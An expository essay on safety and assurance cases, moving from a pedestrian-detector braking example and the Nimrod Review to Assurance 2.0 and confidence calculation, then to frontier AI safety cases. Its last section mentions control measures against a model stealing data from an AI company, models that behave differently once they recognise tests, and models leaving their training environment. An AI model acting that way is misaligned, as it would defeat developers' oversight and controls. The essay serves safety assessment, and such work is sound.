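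Suppose the main claim is that on dry roads in daylight, below 60 km/h, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path at most once in a million demands. The car has a learned detector and a radar guard with conventionally written software. Engineers might let the detector miss one pedestrian in 200 and let the guard fail on one in 10,000 of those misses:

1/200 × 1/10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

This uses up half of the permitted failures. The other half covers the brakes and anything else that both parts depend on.

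| Subclaim | Evidence | A fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| These limits cover every way the car might hit someone | Hazard analysis | Nobody considered a person lying in the road |
| The test encounters resemble those in use | Data records and traffic counts | Owners mostly drive near schools, where more pedestrians are small children |
| The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 200 | A test on 2,100 pedestrians with at most five misses | Labellers overlooked people whom the detector also missed |
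| Slight camera noise causes no extra misses | Proofs about small changes to test images | The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the car's computer rounds |
| The detector does not depend on crossing markings | Inspection of the network, then tests away from crossings | It depends on another cue that nobody looked for |
| The car runs the model that passed the test | Conversion records and an image-by-image comparison | A supplier installed a later version |
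| The guard fails on at most one in 10,000 of the detector's misses | Review of the radar and its software, with track trials | Parked vans hide people from both camera and radar |
| All of this stays true after the car is sold | Monitoring in service | The monitor uses the same detector and overlooks the same people |

The calculation uses only the detector's miss rate and the guard's failure rate. Most of the other evidence helps check whether those two rates are reliable. Inspecting the network may reveal that the test was too easy because nearly everyone in it was on a crossing, but it can't show that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 200. The proofs contribute least. Engineers would probably have to do without them for a full-size detector, and this wouldn't change the calculation.

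The guard's limit is the hardest to support. To test it directly, engineers would need about 30,000 occasions on which the detector missed someone, and a detector that misses one pedestrian in 200 would have to encounter six million pedestrians to produce that many misses. The engineers must instead rely on the physics of radar and a review of software that people wrote and can read. Even this case, which gives the detector real credit, relies on the guard for most of the risk reduction.

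Subclaims can also be true individually but fail to support the conclusion together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that verified components may rest on incompatible assumptions. For example, the detector's testers may count a pedestrian as found after one detection, while the tracking software needs three in a row before it brakes.

### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

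People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may not look hard for facts that would defeat their argument. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft had a recent safety case that should have identified this danger.

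Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people responsible for the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. The remaining checks were a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" and keeping them short. In 2011, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find supporting evidence, and that they should look for ways in which it is unsafe.

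Independent review helps only if reviewers can find the argument. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search that much text for the argument may end up checking its presentation rather than its substance. The paper tested four large language models as reviewers and found them useful as assistants, but some of their comments were invented or too general to act on.

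### Looking for facts that would overturn the case

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is Assurance 2.0, a method that makes searching for facts that would defeat the case part of writing it. The method requires a case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information should change the verdict. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this standard from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also uses it to decide when a case is finished.

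A detector could meet this standard even though somebody will always find a new image that fools it, because one such image does not contradict a claim that allows one miss in 200. Facts about the test are a greater threat to the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what developers measured from what they want to conclude. Here, the test showed that the detector found 2,096 of 2,100 labelled pedestrians, and the developers want to conclude that it misses at most one pedestrian in 200 on the road. That conclusion requires assumptions about the labels and the choice of test encounters.

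A defeater is an objection to any part of the argument. Suppose a reviewer writes, "The labellers may have overlooked people whom the detector also missed." The developers can't treat the argument as sound until they have dealt with this objection, so they ask a second team to relabel the test images, using lidar to help find people. If the second team finds two overlooked pedestrians and the detector missed both, the detector's misses rise from four to six, which exceeds the limit of five. The defeater then stands, and the developers have to improve the detector or change the claim.

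If the second team finds nobody new, the developers can record the defeater as refuted. Another reviewer may then challenge the refutation, for example by arguing that both teams may have followed the same instructions, which never said whether to label a person in a wheelchair.

Some doubts will remain, but developers may accept one as residual only if they can show that being wrong about it would add very little risk. They also have to consider the number of residual doubts, because in Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, a large number of similar doubts can be unacceptable even if each is minor. For example, developers might tolerate ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code, but not a hundred.

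Counting resolved defeaters gives only a partial measure of progress. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says that confidence should reflect both the number and the severity of the defeaters that developers have dealt with. An earlier proposal, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), writes the count as a pair, such as 8|10 when developers have resolved eight of ten defeaters. The pair doesn't show how much confidence each resolution adds, and a team could improve its ratio by inventing easy objections.

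The method doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the right objection either. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining weaknesses. They propose a checklist that covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment at each stage of development. The checklist would prompt questions about labels, but a list isn't enough by itself, since the Nimrod team also had a list of hazards. Assurance 2.0 adequately addresses the Nimrod Review's criticisms only if someone with no stake in approval raises defeaters and can delay the decision until developers resolve them.

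### When two bodies of evidence are better than one

Developers often respond to a weak piece of evidence by adding another. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, calculate how much this helps when both support the same claim. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code. She is 95% confident on the basis of tests and 90% confident on the basis of an automated analysis of the code. If the two leave independent doubts, she can multiply them:

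5% × 10% = 0.5%

Her confidence rises to 99.5%. If the analysis removes only doubts that the tests had already removed, her confidence stays at 95%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by her confidence that the two kinds of evidence are diverse enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too severe if only independence is in doubt, because the tests would still support 95% without the analysis.

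Bev Littlewood and David Wright studied the question in more detail in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007). A "leg" is a line of argument that supports the claim by itself. Their example combined statistical testing and formal verification in a network of conditional probabilities. In one plausible version, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other versions, adding a second leg that came out entirely in favour of the claim lowered confidence in it. They took no position on how often this would happen with real experts and systems.

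In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a much simpler example of how favourable evidence can have this effect. A birdwatcher knows that she is in one of two places. The first has 100 black crows, no white crows and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. If a bird chosen at random is a black crow, she is probably in the second place, where not all crows are black.

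The same can happen with a second leg. Let C be the claim and E₁ the evidence already in hand. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence E₂ lowers confidence in C whenever

P(E₂ | C, E₁) < P(E₂ | not C, E₁)

In words, the new result is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true, given what the assessor already knows. This can happen when both legs depend on the same assumption and would both give favorable results if that assumption were wrong.

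### A training set and a test set with the same mistakes

Suppose the same company labelled the training and test images, and an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that it left faint, distant pedestrians unlabelled in both. If it did, the test would not expose a detector that had learned to ignore them.

The first leg of the argument is a passed test. The second is the training records, which show that the detector reproduces its training labels almost perfectly. This could be because training worked or because the labels leave out the faintest people, which would make them easier to reproduce. The probabilities below are invented.

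| Situation | Chance beforehand | Chance of passing the test | Chance of a near-perfect fit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good labels, good detector | 72% | 95% | 50% |
| Good labels, poor detector | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| Faint people left out, poor detector | 10% | 95% | 90% |

Before seeing any evidence, the assessor is 72% confident that the detector is good. The passed test alone would raise her confidence to 87%, and the training record alone would raise it to 79%. With both, her confidence is 80%, so adding the training record to the passed test lowers it by seven points.

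Once the detector has passed the test, the assessor has little reason to worry that the detector is poor and the labels are good, because a poor detector would probably have failed against good labels. Her remaining doubt is mostly about the labels. A near-perfect fit is more likely if the labels are bad, so it increases that doubt.

She should look for evidence that would be different if the labels were bad. Suppose an independent team relabels a sample, and has a 95% chance of reporting no omissions if the labels are good but only a 10% chance if they are bad. A clean report would raise her confidence after the passed test from 87% to 97%. Adding the training record would then barely change her confidence.

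Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example for ordinary software, also with invented figures. A program and the "oracle" that judges its tests both come from the same specification, which may be wrong. Correct software would pass 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software would also pass 33% of the time. A pass therefore only triples the odds that the software is correct, raising confidence from 98.5% to 99.5%. If developers first check that the specification is good enough to test against, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time, and a pass counts for more than twice as much.

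### Numbers for the whole case

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for combining judgements like these into one confidence figure for the main claim. They tried to reproduce each published example, then looked for a variation that would produce an implausible answer. They found that proposers usually supported their methods with a plausible worked example rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study, and concluded that nobody should recommend such methods for approval decisions without further validation.

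Bloomfield and Rushby recount some of the counterexamples. In one, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another affects methods that average the confidence in subclaims. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the developer splits the stronger one into ten, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

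Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a reviewer using Assurance 2.0 would reject the first argument before calculating a number, because nobody could accept such a doubtful hazard list as true. They call the second example contrived, since each of ten small test campaigns would deserve less confidence than the single large one. These replies deal with the extreme cases but not with less extreme ones. If a car is safe only when its developers have controlled both of two hazards, confidence in its safety can't exceed confidence in the weaker subclaim, here 50%. An average of 72.5% is too high, so the method depends on a reviewer rejecting the weak subclaim first.

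They have also changed their own methods. In 2024 they described two calculations in which, oddly, removing a branch of the argument raised the calculated confidence. They acknowledged this at the time and no longer recommend either calculation for general use. This supports Graydon and Holloway's demand for validation.

But avoiding numbers can also cause problems. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers trusted a risk estimate that left out much of what worried the engineers. They use confidence figures mainly to compare arguments and find weak points, and give little weight to the absolute values.

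One simple calculation is useful even with rough inputs. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the case for the detector's limit of one miss in 200. If the case is wrong, she thinks the detector might miss one pedestrian in ten. The miss rate she should expect is

0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0098

or nearly twice the limit. More than half of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so checking the labels again may be worth more than another small improvement to the detector.

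### When the model is most of the system

The detector's safety case starts from a car, a road and a short list of ways someone could be hurt. A general-purpose model has no such starting point because different customers use it for different tasks. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover what a general-purpose model can do after training it. Critics can therefore object that a model without a fixed use has no fixed hazards, so its safety case has no definite claim to support.

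The objection is weaker once somebody has chosen a use for the model. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, and developers can list what might go wrong in that use. But the model's supplier may update it without telling the government, and the case would then no longer describe the model in use.

Most proposed cases about the model itself specify a harm rather than a use. In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Developers describe how an attack might happen, choose test tasks that stand in for its difficult steps, and show that the model fails them. In 2025, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues sketched a case that control measures would stop a model working inside an AI company from stealing data, even if it tried. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues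 (2025) sketched a case that training a model through debates could make it honest enough for a particular use.

System cards, the reports developers publish when they release a model, contain much of the same evidence but rarely arrange it into one argument. Two cards from 2025 distinguish taking precautions from establishing that a system is dangerous. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 accompanied a decision to apply stricter protections because tests had not ruled out serious help with weapons. In its card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated the system as highly capable in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

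| Document | Claim about the model | Claim about surrounding measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack template | It can't do the difficult steps | The main argument doesn't need any |
| Control sketch | Testers have found out how well it could steal data | Controls work at least as well in use as in the tests |
| Debate sketch | It is honest enough and will stay so | The chosen use tolerates some errors |
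| Claude Opus 4 card | Dangerous ability not ruled out | Filters limit misuse, and security measures protect the weights |
| ChatGPT agent card | Possibly dangerous, but trained to refuse | Monitors and account bans limit misuse |

When developers can no longer argue that a model is incapable, they rely more on the measures around it, which brings them closer to the dependability perspective. But many of those measures, such as filters that classify requests, are also learned and may fail on the same unusual requests as the model. The arguments about the model also share a defeater, because a model that recognises tests may behave differently in use.

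Claims about people's response to a problem can be just as weak. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and shut the system down. The paper's estimates for the three steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Bloomfield and Rushby later confirmed that multiplying is correct here, because each step depends on the one before:

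0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 22%

Each step might look tolerable in a system card that described it separately, but an assurance case shows that the plan would probably fail.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Such a case can't rely on tests of the finished model, which doesn't exist yet. But it covers a definite setting, the developer's own computers, staff and networks, which partly answers the objection about hazards. Developers can list ways a model might leave its training environment or misuse its tools, and the agent incidents of 2026 give them real examples. They can also check the barriers before the run resumes. The claim about the model is harder to support, because training may give it abilities it lacked when they wrote the case. They would need to state which abilities the barriers can withstand, test for those abilities at regular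 intervals, and stop the run if the model got close to them.
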